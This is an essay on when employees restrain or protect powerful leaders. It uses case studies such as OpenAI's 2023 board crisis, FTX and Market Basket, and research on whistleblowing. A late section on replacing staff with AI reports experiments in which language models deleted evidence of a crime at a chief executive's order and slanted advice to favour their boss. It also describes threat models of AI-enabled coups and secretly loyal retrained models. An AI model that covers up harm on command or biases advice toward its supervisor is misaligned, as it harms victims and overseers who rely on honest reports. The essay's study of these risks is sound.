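Most of these studies measured only how strongly employees identified with their organization, which is different from personal loyalty to its leader. Some measured identification with a supervisor, which is closer to that loyalty. In 2019 Hana Johnson and Elizabeth Umphress reported two field studies of unethical acts meant to benefit a supervisor. Employees who identified strongly with their supervisor were more likely to commit such acts, but this link was weaker among those who saw being moral as an important part of who they were. In *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, which covers 67 samples, Luan, Zhao and colleagues list identification with the supervisor among the factors linked to unethical acts meant to benefit an organization.

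Transformational leaders, who inspire staff with a vision and encourage them to put common goals first, are the closest match in this literature to a charismatic founder. Effelsberg and Solga (2015) asked 900 employees to rate 112 middle and senior managers. Managers rated as more transformational identified more with their companies, but were neither more nor less willing to break rules for the company. In two earlier studies with a colleague, Effelsberg and Solga had found that employees of transformational leaders were more willing to break rules for their company. Employees' identification with the company helped explain the link, and their ethical dispositions affected how strongly identification increased their willingness.

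These results suggest that an honest and inspiring leader can end up with staff who would lie for the company. A dishonest leader may exploit the same willingness more easily. Employees' admiration does not indicate whether their leader is honest, because in the 2015 study it was unrelated to what the managers themselves were prepared to do.

Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, combined 129 studies and found that employees with unethical leaders were moderately more likely to break rules for the company. The results varied widely between studies. One check suggested that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, though another did not find enough missing studies to change the estimate. Pooling also cannot fix a bias that may arise when the same person rates the boss's ethics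 and their own, since they may describe the boss as worse to excuse their own behavior.

Experiments can avoid that problem. *Feeling Obliged to Follow* gave 615 full-time employees an online task with a rule that would benefit the organization but might be unethical. Beforehand, it prompted some to think about work and others about their private lives. Thinking about work made people more likely to follow the rule if they already believed that subordinates should defer to their superiors. Messages from a leader who encouraged staff to use their own judgement removed the effect. This is better evidence of cause than a survey, but the participants had no career at stake and no history with the leader.

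### Reporting someone close

A more direct test of loyalty is whether people will report someone they know. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, ran five studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 83 people said whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who put fairness first were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Average willingness fell as the relationship to the offender became closer, from 5.3 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 4.3 for a close relative.

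The next two studies were experiments in which participants wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, and then answered the same questions about reporting. In the first, with 142 people, the fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47. The difference was large for friends and relatives but almost disappeared for strangers. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, so in the second, with 151 people, Waytz and his co-authors presented the essay task and the questions as two separate studies. The gap shrank but remained, at 4.67 against 4.30.

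The published statistics for that second experiment contain an error. The paper gives the same *t* statistic as for the first experiment, 2.78, with a *p*-value of 0.029. With 151 participants, a *t* of 2.78 would give a *p*-value of about 0.006. A *t* of about 2.2 would fit both the reported *p*-value and the averages, so somebody probably copied 2.78 from the first experiment. Correcting the error would not change the conclusion, but the evidence is modest.

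In the fourth study, 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had reported someone they knew, or had decided not to. Fairness played a part for 44 of the 61 who had reported someone. Loyalty played a part for 36 of the 74 who had kept quiet, so slightly more than half of them apparently had other reasons. People may also prefer to remember their silence as loyalty rather than fear.

Only the last study gave participants what looked like a real chance to report someone. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw substandard work supposedly done by a previous worker. The fairness group was more willing than the loyalty group to report this person and recommend a ban (4.36 versus 3.72). But the worker was a stranger invented by the researchers, and participants risked nothing by reporting them.

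Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes later research by the same three psychologists, who surveyed 150 people from many professions. Concern for others and loyalty were both associated with decisions about whistleblowing, but participants underestimated these two motives and expected organizational factors to matter far more than they did. A company that asks its staff why nobody spoke up may therefore hear a lot about reporting procedures and little about loyalty.

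People are also bad at predicting whether they would defy authority. In an experiment published in 2012 by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, a researcher asked 149 students to recruit their friends for a clearly harmful study. The students could comply, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee. The experimenters described the situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do.

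| | Students who predicted their own behavior | Students in the actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The students had no long relationship with the researcher and no job to lose, yet most of them did as he asked. It is therefore risky to assume that people who say on a questionnaire that they would report wrongdoing would actually do so, and this applies to most of the studies by Waytz and his co-authors. Loyal and less loyal people might still differ in real situations, but the proportion who would act is probably much lower than the proportion who say they would.

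### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) avoids the problem of hypothetical questions by examining all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In the paper's 2007 version, employees uncovered 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent and the media 14 percent. Before Congress tightened the rules on corporate reporting in 2002, people whose job included looking for fraud found only 35 percent of the cases.

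So employees do act as a check, and are about as useful as any other single group. But this sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, and the same three economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds never come to light. If both figures applied to the same set of frauds, employees would have exposed only about 6 percent of the total. Many employees at the other companies could not have spoken up because they knew nothing about the fraud, which was true of most staff at FTX.

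The prospect of money made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. The law often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees had exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. The rewards did not seem to produce more frivolous lawsuits. Employees need some such incentive because most of those who spoke up suffered for it. Among the whistleblowers whose names were public, 82 percent said their company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties.

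Companies can also use money to discourage whistleblowing. In 2016 Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal reported that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. The misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which makes its value especially sensitive to bad news. Suppose an employee has 1,000 options to buy shares at $40 each, and the shares trade at $50. The employee would gain $10,000 by exercising them. If news of a fraud reduces the share price by 20 percent, to $40, that gain disappears. An employee with $10,000 in ordinary shares would lose only $2,000.

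The companies may not have granted the options to keep people quiet. Fast-growing companies tend to use options heavily, and executives who inflate profits have other reasons to promise staff a share in the rising stock price. Employees might also have kept quiet out of gratitude, without thinking about their stock options, in which case the grants created loyalty as well as a financial interest. Still, options can discourage complaints before anyone makes one, whereas FTX had to pay its critics individually after they complained.

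### What carries over to a leader seeking power

None of these researchers studied employees whose leader was trying to escape a board's control, so applying their findings to that situation takes some guesswork. The finding about nurses and high-status supervisors is probably the most useful, because a founder whom investors and the press admire has far more status than the head of a hospital ward. An employee who objects to the founder's growing power is also criticizing the person who benefits from it, which makes the objection the most threatening kind of prohibitive voice. Identifying with the company may not encourage employees to object either, because they may see the founder and the company as the same thing, as one signatory of the Uber petition did.

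Employees may also report a leader's attempts to gain power less often than the fraud figures suggest. Most people recognize theft and false accounting as wrong, and agencies investigate both. But a leader who wants more power may do nothing illegal. He might fill board seats with friends, give directors information late, or promote executives who never argue. An employee who notices this has no obvious authority to report it to and no prospect of a reward, and may reasonably think it is the directors' business.

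How many employees know about the leader's conduct could matter more than how loyal they are on average. If each of *n* people would report it independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the 9.4 percent rate from the student experiment, that chance is 26 percent if three people know and more than 99 percent if 50 do. If loyalty halved each person's probability, the chance with 50 people would still be about 91 percent. This helps explain why a leader with something to hide would rather confine it to a small group than try to win over the whole staff.

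Stopping a leader through refusal is harder, because it usually takes many people at once. At the same 9.4 percent rate, only about five of the 50 would report anything, and the other 45 could carry on with the work. Even the chance of at least one report may be lower than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that people decide separately. Fifty colleagues who all believe that objecting is dangerous, or who are all waiting for the same senior person to go first, may be no more likely to produce a report than a group of three.

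## When staff restrain a leader and when they protect one

Employees usually need to act in large numbers to restrain a leader, and even then they may fail if the board supports that leader. In November 2021 more than 1,500 people at Activision Blizzard, an American video-game publisher, asked their chief executive, Bobby Kotick, to resign, but he kept the job for another two years.

### The Activision Blizzard petition

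California had sued the company that July, alleging sexual harassment and discrimination. On 16 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Kotick had known about allegations of sexual misconduct for years and had not told the directors about some of them. The board declared its support for him that day, and more than 100 employees walked out. Two days later a workers' group published a petition asking him to resign and let shareholders choose his successor without his input.

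The petition began with more than 500 names and had over 1,500 by the next day (Francis, 2021, *Over 1,500 Activision Blizzard employees sign petition calling for Kotick's removal*). The highest published count appears to be 1,600, in PC Gamer's *1,600 Activision Blizzard employees sign petition demanding Bobby Kotick's removal* (2021). GameSpot's *Hundreds Of Activision Blizzard Employees Call For Bobby Kotick To Resign* (2021) puts the workforce at more than 9,500, so 1,600 signatures would be about 17 percent. The true share of employees was probably a little lower, because some signatories were contractors.

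The signatories believed that Kotick held "a substantial portion of the voting rights", but by then he owned less than 1 percent of the shares and depended on the directors' support. Fortune (2021) reported that some shareholders also wanted him out, but they held 4.8 million shares, or about 0.6 percent. Dismissing him without cause could have cost up to $265 million. The company made a $2.2 billion profit in 2020, so the cost alone probably did not stop the directors.

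Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard in January 2022, and Kotick left at the end of 2023, after the sale closed. Microsoft had first raised the idea with him the day after the petition appeared. The scandal had lowered the share price and so may have helped bring about the sale that ended his tenure, but nothing suggests the petition did. It is also uncertain whether the directors were wrong to keep him. When California settled its case in December 2023, it accepted that no court or independent investigation had found that Kotick or the board handled misconduct improperly.

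### Twelve conflicts compared

In the first eight conflicts in this table, staff protected a leader. In the last four, they tried to restrain one.

| Conflict | What started it | What staff knew | What they stood to lose | Could they leave together? | Who else backed the leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The board dismissed Altman | Almost none of the evidence | A share sale, perhaps the whole company | Yes, to Microsoft | Investors, Microsoft, most executives | He returned |
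| Market Basket, 2014 | The board dismissed Arthur T. | How he had treated them for decades | Good pay and profit sharing | No, but they could stop deliveries | His sisters, customers, suppliers | He returned |
| Market Basket, 2025 | The board suspended, then dismissed him | Both sides' public arguments | Less, since the board promised to keep profit sharing | No, and few tried to stop work | A minority of the owners | He stayed out |
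| NVC Lighting, 2012 | Wu Changjiang resigned | Some of the accusations | Pay and familiar managers | No, but they could stop production | Distributors, suppliers, later a new investor | He returned |
| NVC Lighting, 2014 | The board dismissed him | More serious accusations | Jobs at the plant they held | No, but they could close part of the business | Few people with votes | He stayed out |
| Arm China, 2022 | The authorities registered his replacement | At least that the board had accused him | Unclear | Perhaps, but they made no such threat | None of the main shareholders | He lost control |
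| Uber, 2017 | Investors made Kalanick resign | Public reports of harassment | Little, if the business recovered | Perhaps, but they made no such threat | One venture investor | He did not return as chief executive |
| FTX, 2022 | Alameda spent customers' money | A few insiders knew; most staff did not | For insiders, wealth, friends and liberty | Yes, but the insiders stayed | He controlled both companies | Silence until the collapse |
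| Alameda, 2018 | Managers lost trust in Bankman-Fried | Poor records and his conduct at work | Their jobs | Yes, and about half the staff left | He owned the firm | He stayed |
| SpaceX, 2022 | Musk's posts on Twitter | His public behaviour | Their jobs | Perhaps, but they made no such threat | The company's president | The company dismissed eight engineers |
| Activision Blizzard, 2021 | A report on Kotick's handling of misconduct | Allegations in the press | Jobs or promotion, if he retaliated | Perhaps, but they made no such threat | The board | He stayed until after the sale |
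| OpenAI, 2026 | Brockman's political donations | The public record of his gifts | OpenAI's reputation | They warned that colleagues might go to rivals | The political committee he funded | He dropped a second donation |

In three of the seven campaigns, loyal staff got their leader back, and each time someone with money also wanted him back. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, Arthur T. could borrow enough to buy out his cousins, and Wang Donglei bought into NVC. In the other four, the leader had no such backer.

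Of the four attempts at restraint, only the objections to Brockman's donations worked. Brockman could do what staff wanted and keep his job, while Kotick and Bankman-Fried would have had to give up theirs. But the SpaceX engineers did not ask Musk to leave either, and their attempt still failed.

### Being hard to replace

Staff can put pressure on a board or a leader only if losing them would hurt, which depends partly on how rare their skills are. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that thousands of people could do most jobs at a company like Airbnb or Snap. But it cites an unnamed technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art AI model, although the number has since grown.

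Staff can also put pressure on a board when their skills are easy to find. Market Basket's warehouse workers had fairly common skills, but the company could not replace them all before the shelves emptied. The cost of holding out is about the weekly cost of the stoppage multiplied by the number of weeks needed to replace the staff. Suppose two companies have equally loyal staff and each loses $5 million a week during a stoppage. A board that needs four weeks to replace them faces a loss of $20 million and may accept it, while one that needs 40 weeks faces a loss of $200 million and may reinstate the leader.

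The harm from losing staff also depends on whether the company relies mainly on work they have already finished, as Twitter did in 2022, or on work they have yet to do, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### Which side staff take

Staff who are hard to replace can use their power either to restrain a leader or to protect one. Most of FTX's employees were no check on Bankman-Fried because they didn't know about his misconduct. The managers who turned against him at Alameda in 2018 had worked closely enough with him to see the problems. But staff who know about misconduct don't always oppose it. Ellison, Wang and Singh knew far more than those managers and stayed, and Sutskever signed the letter supporting Altman even though he had written the case against Altman.

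Employees' own interests partly explain whether they restrain a leader or protect one. OpenAI's employees expected to lose money if Altman stayed out. Market Basket's employees expected worse pay under the cousins in 2014 but had less to fear from the new management in 2025. Brockman's colleagues thought his donations were hurting the company, so their interests favoured restraining him. Some employees act against their financial interests, as Jacob Coxon did when he gave up shares to criticize Anthropic, but a board would be unwise to count on many people doing the same.

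Earlier departures matter because they change who is left to decide. By the time FTX began taking customers' money, Alameda's most determined critics had been gone for at least a year. OpenAI had lost the founders of Anthropic almost three years before its board dismissed Altman. Directors can also benefit when a leader's allies are absent, as Market Basket's did in 2025 after suspending Arthur T.'s main lieutenants.

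Staff may also side with whoever they expect to win. In Granovetter's threshold model, a few visible defections in either direction can draw in people who had no strong view. A workforce that supported its leader almost unanimously one year might therefore abandon him the next, even if most employees' opinions had changed only a little.

### Silence and public campaigns

FTX's insiders protected Bankman-Fried by keeping what they knew secret, while OpenAI's staff protected Altman by saying publicly what they wanted. People might call both loyalty, but they work differently and fail for different reasons.

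Staff can protect a leader by keeping what they know from the directors or the authorities. Only the few people who know have to stay silent, but a single defector can end this protection. Staff can also campaign publicly, which protects the leader by making the board's decision too damaging to uphold. A campaign needs a large part of the workforce but can survive many refusals. The 23 OpenAI employees who did not sign the petition had no visible effect on the result. A leader can have one kind of protection without the other. Silence protected Bankman-Fried, who never needed a petition, while Altman's staff campaigned for him after insiders had already gone to the directors.

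Staff silence and staff walkouts also require different remedies. Directors can make silence harder to maintain by speaking to employees without the chief executive present, hiring auditors the chief executive did not choose, and protecting people who report problems. These measures would not stop a walkout. To withstand one, directors need a successor whom staff will accept, an explanation for the leader's removal, and a credible promise about pay and shares. OpenAI's directors had overcome the silence but were unprepared for the staff campaign to reinstate Sam Altman.

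### What famous revolts cannot show

These twelve conflicts are poor evidence of how often loyal staff defeat a board. Journalists wrote about most of them because they were dramatic, and there is much less to write about in an uneventful dismissal.

Suppose that 1,000 boards dismiss their chief executives, and that staff campaign for the old leader at 40 of the companies and succeed at 10. Staff then win a quarter of their campaigns and reverse 1 percent of all dismissals. But if the press covers all 10 successes and only 10 of the 30 failures, someone who follows the news would conclude that staff win half of these campaigns. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to know the real ones.

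The bias runs in more than one direction. Famous revolts probably exaggerate how often staff overturn a board's decision, but they also omit companies where insiders kept a leader's misconduct secret and no dismissal followed. FTX's insiders are known only because the company collapsed. Quiet restraint is also missing, because when a finance director talks a founder out of an improper payment, usually nobody outside the room finds out.

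A fair sample would start with a complete list of companies, such as every firm above a certain size that raised venture capital in one country over ten years. Researchers would then look for every time a director, auditor or employee recorded a serious concern about the chief executive. These cases would include uncontested dismissals, boards that considered a dismissal and backed down, petitions that failed, and complaints that led the leader to change course. For each case, they would record what staff knew, what they could lose, who held the votes and who was still in charge several years later. They should also define success before looking at outcomes, because returning to the job, keeping a board seat and surviving an investigation are different results.

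Such a study would be hard to do. Board minutes are private, and court cases such as Market Basket's cover only the disputes that owners were willing to litigate. The sample would also have to be large. Even if researchers examined 300 dismissals and found no reversals, they could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would still leave about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

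### Replacing staff with AI systems

The leaders in all twelve conflicts needed people to do most of the work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a future leader might not. Their forecast concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as cyber attacks, weapons development and strategy. None of the past conflicts tests it, and different behavior by OpenAI's staff in 2023 would not have made it more likely to be true.

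Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person could do those jobs, refusals and strikes would no longer stop that person. The leader could even replace loyal supporters, who might otherwise change their minds. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines AI systems that companies use internally, similarly argues that a small group with advanced AI could carry out a coup that would once have required many conspirators.

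Removing people from a plan could matter a lot, even though each person is a weak check. If 50 people decided independently whether to report a plot, at least one would almost certainly do so at the 9.4 percent reporting rate from the student experiment. If AI systems did the work of 45 of them, the chance of a report would fall to 39 percent. The leader could also choose the remaining five for their loyalty.

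However, automation might strengthen staff for a time before it weakens them. If AI systems do most of a laboratory's work but nothing runs without 20 technicians, those technicians could stop the whole laboratory by refusing to work. The leader would then have a strong reason to pay them well, select them carefully or automate their jobs next. Once their jobs were automated, they could no longer restrain the leader by threatening to leave.

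Whether AI systems that replace staff would refuse a leader's harmful orders depends on how developers train them. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated job monitoring messages at a cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then said he had taken care of the employee "permanently" and ordered the model to delete the messages. Each model went through the scenario ten times, and the models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs.

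Seven models deleted evidence in every run and four never did, so only five behaved differently from one run to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. If a leader hires 50 people, a few will probably object, but 50 copies of the same model may all object or all obey. A leader could therefore test several models and keep an obedient one, without waiting for doubters to leave. These results come from one scenario with one set of instructions, and a model that always obeyed here might refuse a different order. Some of the models may also have recognized that it was a test.

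An AI adviser might favour its boss even if nobody asked it to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending. When the chief executive's $250,000 bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget, while models that reported to an outside auditor recommended cutting 4.3 points more. That difference could be due to chance, and three of the eight models showed no significant effect when they reported to the chief executive. The result was clearer in a follow-up with four models, where the shift was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. If newer models do the same, a board might receive biased advice with no improper order for an investigator to find.

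Some developers want AI systems to refuse harmful orders in place of human staff. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation, and asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required. Claude should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so its leaders could in principle change both. For now they would need researchers to retrain the model, which makes those researchers an important check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a chief executive could eventually have AI systems do the retraining and secretly make each new generation loyal to one person.

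One reply to their report is that companies don't have to train an AI system that obeys every instruction. That would help, but a system that refuses on its own judgement may also refuse when it is wrong, and people must be able to correct it. Another reply is that the plan would be very risky for the leader. Most people would oppose it, so the leader could not safely have them supervise the AI systems and would have to trust those systems to hand over the power they seized. This might deter a cautious leader, but an overconfident one could go ahead anyway.

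A leader may also gain excessive power without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that if AI displaces most workers, most people will lose economic and political power whether or not anyone plans it. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks developed over centuries for people would automatically work against vast, fast AI workforces. A company's directors might face a small version of this problem. They meet a few times a year and rely on employees to warn them between meetings. An AI workforce could carry out many decisions before the next meeting without any employee being asked to help.

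## When may employees override a board?

Employees may be able to force a company's directors to reverse a decision as long as the company needs them. Arguments about whether they are entitled to do so, especially in OpenAI's case, often mix up three questions: whether employees may threaten to leave, whether the directors should give in, and whether the result is legitimate, meaning that the people who end up in charge have a rightful claim to be there.

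Suppose a small hospital dismisses a surgeon for falsifying records, and the other surgeons threaten to resign unless he returns. They are free to resign, and the hospital may have to take him back because patients would otherwise go without operations. But the threat doesn't strengthen his claim to the job.

### Whether staff may threaten to leave

Nobody has to keep working for a board they distrust, and employees who are free to resign individually are generally free to resign together. American labour law gives less protection to those who protest without resigning. It protects joint protests about who manages employees mainly when the choice of manager affects their working conditions, so a company may be able to dismiss people who walk out in protest at a change of leader.

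Executives have more obligations to their company than other employees do. In 1966 the California Supreme Court held that the president of a law-book publisher had breached his duty to the company by secretly helping a competitor recruit its staff while he still worked there. OpenAI's executives campaigned openly, but an executive who urges a whole department to leave still needs a stronger justification than an engineer who signs a letter.

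A threat can also be wrong because its organizers deceived or frightened the people who joined it, but even if they didn't, it matters who they were. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's report that Altman went home after his dismissal and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". By his own account, he was on calls for more than 12 hours a day. Employees kept their right to leave, but their letter is weaker evidence of independent judgement if Altman, who stood to benefit from it, was helping to run the campaign.

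Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees should object loudly and sometimes quit and speak out, because companies fear losing talent and governments often act too slowly. OpenAI's staff used similar pressure to protect a leader in 2023, when they threatened in a letter to leave. The threat was not wrong in itself, so anyone who agrees with Wiblin has to judge the letter by what its signatories wanted and knew.

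### The case for staff pressure

Employees have a claim to be heard partly because they live with the consequences of a board's decisions. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that an employer is a kind of government, because it gives people orders and punishes those who disobey. She calls such a government private when the people under it have no say in how it rules and no standing to hold it to account. She answers the usual objection, that unhappy workers can quit, by pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

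Her argument supports giving workers a regular say, which is different from letting them rescue a particular leader. OpenAI's signatories did not ask for seats on the board or a vote on future chief executives, and they had no more formal power over Altman after he returned than before. The campaigners at NVC Lighting did ask for board seats in 2012, but for managers and distributors rather than factory workers.

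Employees also know the company better than directors who meet a few times a year. They can tell which projects depend on the chief executive and which managers would leave with him. But OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman over what he had told them, and a researcher who knew how well a model worked might not have known how he had described it to the board.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had a better claim to relevant knowledge. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and need to be able to discuss them without fear. They ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan employees had posted in support of Altman in 2023. A company that depends on its staff has good reason to listen to them, but this dependence does not make the staff right in either case.

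In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues that employees invest their labour in a company much as shareholders invest money, and that both groups should govern it. She proposes a chamber for each group, with the chief executive needing majority support in both. Staff representatives at such a company could resist a chief executive's dismissal and demand the evidence for it before voting, but they could not choose a leader alone.

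Germany gives employees a weaker form of this power. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the top executives, though a chair chosen by the shareholders can break ties. Volkswagen replaced its chief executive, Herbert Diess, in 2022 after long conflicts with employee representatives, partly over possible job cuts. The company's controlling families had also lost confidence in him, so employees did not remove him alone, but their board seats gave them a say in who ran the company without having to threaten to leave.

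Staff may also be the only people able to correct a mistaken board in time. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. State attorneys general can sue a nonprofit's directors, but a case may take months or years. The directors' mistakes could also hurt people outside the company. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said the episode had "set back the promise of artificial intelligence", according to Fortune (2023). He had money at stake, but the risk of wider harm was real. Still, a hasty process does not prove that the directors were wrong about Altman, and staff may have replaced a badly handled decision with a worse one by reinstating him.

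### The people outside the company

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a public statement of its principles, says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act for someone else's benefit. The Charter also promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and others that could get in the way of broad benefit. Its drafters therefore foresaw that staff might want something at odds with the mission.

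Toner relied on this duty when she defended the dismissal. She says in NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired* that the board existed to put the public good ahead of profits and investors' interests, and to provide independent oversight rather than "just helping the CEO to raise more money". If people have a claim to influence a decision because they bear its consequences, then everyone whom OpenAI's technology might harm has a claim too, though none of them could sign the letter.

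*The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, helps explain why the employees' shares matter. It defines owners as people who have the right both to control a firm and to receive its profits. A nonprofit may not pay its profits to the people who control it. Hansmann argues that this form suits cases where donors or customers cannot easily check what they are getting, because the ban on paying out profits gives them less reason to fear being cheated for profit.

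OpenAI's structure was meant to keep control separate from profit. For a few days in November 2023, employees with shares had something close to an owner's power, although the company was not designed to be employee-owned. People outside OpenAI lost some of the protection the separation was supposed to give them.

Employees can fairly reply that humanity had not chosen the directors either. The directors also had personal interests. Toner had no shares to protect, but she did have an interest in keeping her board seat. According to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*, she had co-written a paper arguing that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush out their own products. Altman said the paper had harmed OpenAI and sought support for removing her from the board.

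This reply weakens the directors' claim to speak for humanity, but it does not give employees a better one. A court can hold a nonprofit's directors to its stated purpose, while its engineers have no comparable duty to outsiders, and nobody can sue them for putting the value of their own shares first.

### Whether the mission is larger than the structure

Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Brockman similarly described the technology as bigger than corporate structures or any one person. They were defending OpenAI's decision to add a for-profit business, but staff could use the same argument to answer the Charter. If the board's powers exist to serve the mission, directors who let OpenAI collapse to protect those powers would be putting the structure ahead of the mission.

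Sincere people disagree about what the mission requires. Sutskever thought it required saving OpenAI, whereas Toner had said that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A governance structure determines who decides in such cases. If anyone who believes in the mission may set that structure aside, the decision passes to whoever has the most leverage, which in 2023 included employees with a lot of money at stake. Sutskever's principle could still justify overriding a board in an emergency, but someone independent should then be able to examine whether the emergency was real.

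In November 2026 Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's Decoder podcast, asked Toner whether she would make the same decision again. She answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said we would be in a bad position if our hopes for the future depended on one person being trustworthy. She wanted different structures, and more people with more perspectives taking part.

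That is a strong objection to a campaign for one man's return, but employees could use it against the board, since more than 700 people have more perspectives than four. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet showed when a larger group is more likely to be right. If five people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority is right about 68 percent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure rises to about 98 percent.

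But OpenAI's employees did not judge independently, since they could see who had signed, and few of them knew what the directors knew. If everyone follows the same five executives, the group is no more reliable than those five. And if the available information is misleading enough to push each person's chance of being right below 50 percent, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Toner's argument therefore supports bringing more people into the decision before a crisis, when they can hear evidence and disagree.

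### When directors should give in

Directors may have to give in to employees who are wrong to demand a leader's return. Let *A* be the value to the people the board serves if the company survives without the leader, *B* the value if the leader returns, and *C* the value if the company collapses. If refusing leads to collapse with probability *p*, the expected value of refusing is (1 − *p*)*A* + *pC*, compared with *B* for giving in. When *A* is greater than *C*, giving in is better if *p* is greater than (*A* − *B*)/(*A* − *C*).

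If *A* is 10, *B* is 7 and *C* is 0, the directors should give in if they think the chance of collapse is above 30 percent. If *C* is instead 6, perhaps because a careful competitor would hire most of the researchers, they should give in only if they think the chance is above 75 percent. If *C* is at least as high as *B*, they should never give in. Sutskever and Toner could therefore agree about Altman's honesty and about how many staff would leave, and still disagree about what to do, because they valued OpenAI's survival differently.

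*B* should also include the damage that giving in does to later boards. If a future chief executive can ignore the directors because staff have defeated them before, *B* might be 5 rather than 7. With *C* at 0, the directors should then give in only if the chance of collapse is above 50 percent. These values are invented, and real directors would have to guess them within days. But the calculation shows that a board can be right to give in to a threat without accepting that the leader deserved to return.

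### Changing the facts

Suppose OpenAI's directors had published their evidence on the Friday and 747 people had still signed the letter. Nobody could then say the staff had acted in ignorance, and the directors would have had more reason to reconsider whether Altman's conduct justified dismissal. But the signatories would still have had financial interests, and outsiders would still have had nobody to speak for them. Some of the evidence would also have been ambiguous. thezvi quotes people who were on a call after the dismissal in which the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. He reportedly replied, "I can't change my personality," though he does not remember saying it. Employees might have taken that as a confession or only as exasperation.

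A secret ballot would deal with pressure from colleagues. If 95 percent had backed Altman in private, it would be hard to attribute the result to fear, but if only 55 percent had, the directors might reasonably have held out and tried to win over more of the staff. Harvard's professors were similarly divided in March 2005, when they voted 218 to 185, with 18 abstentions, that they lacked confidence in the university's president, Larry Summers, who later joined OpenAI's board. The vote was not binding and the university's governing board supported him, but he announced his resignation 11 months later. The professors owned no shares in Harvard, and many had tenure, which made it safer to vote against him.

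Without the share sale, the OpenAI letter would have been only slightly better evidence of what staff believed, because employees would still have owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. If nearly all of them had wanted Altman back even with their pay and shares guaranteed, the directors could not have attributed the letter to financial motives.

Suppose instead that the directors had dismissed an honest chief executive for discovering that they were taking bribes. They would be betraying their duty to outsiders, so employees would be justified in forcing them out, especially if a regulator could not act in time. But the staff would have good reason to ask for independent directors and an investigation, and to leave the new board free to decide about the chief executive, since an honest leader could survive that process. The leader's allies should not choose the new directors,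 because the new board would then be as unaccountable as the old one.

If the 747 employees had instead demanded Altman's dismissal for deceiving the board, some people who condemned their real letter would probably have praised that demand. They could defend the difference by arguing that wrongly forcing out a chief executive is easier to correct than wrongly forcing out the directors. The board can rehire a chief executive, as OpenAI's did within five days, but a leader whose staff force out the directors may help choose the people who will judge him next. This is a reason to ask for more evidence before helping a leader defeat a board than before opposing one, though it does not justify every campaign against a leader.

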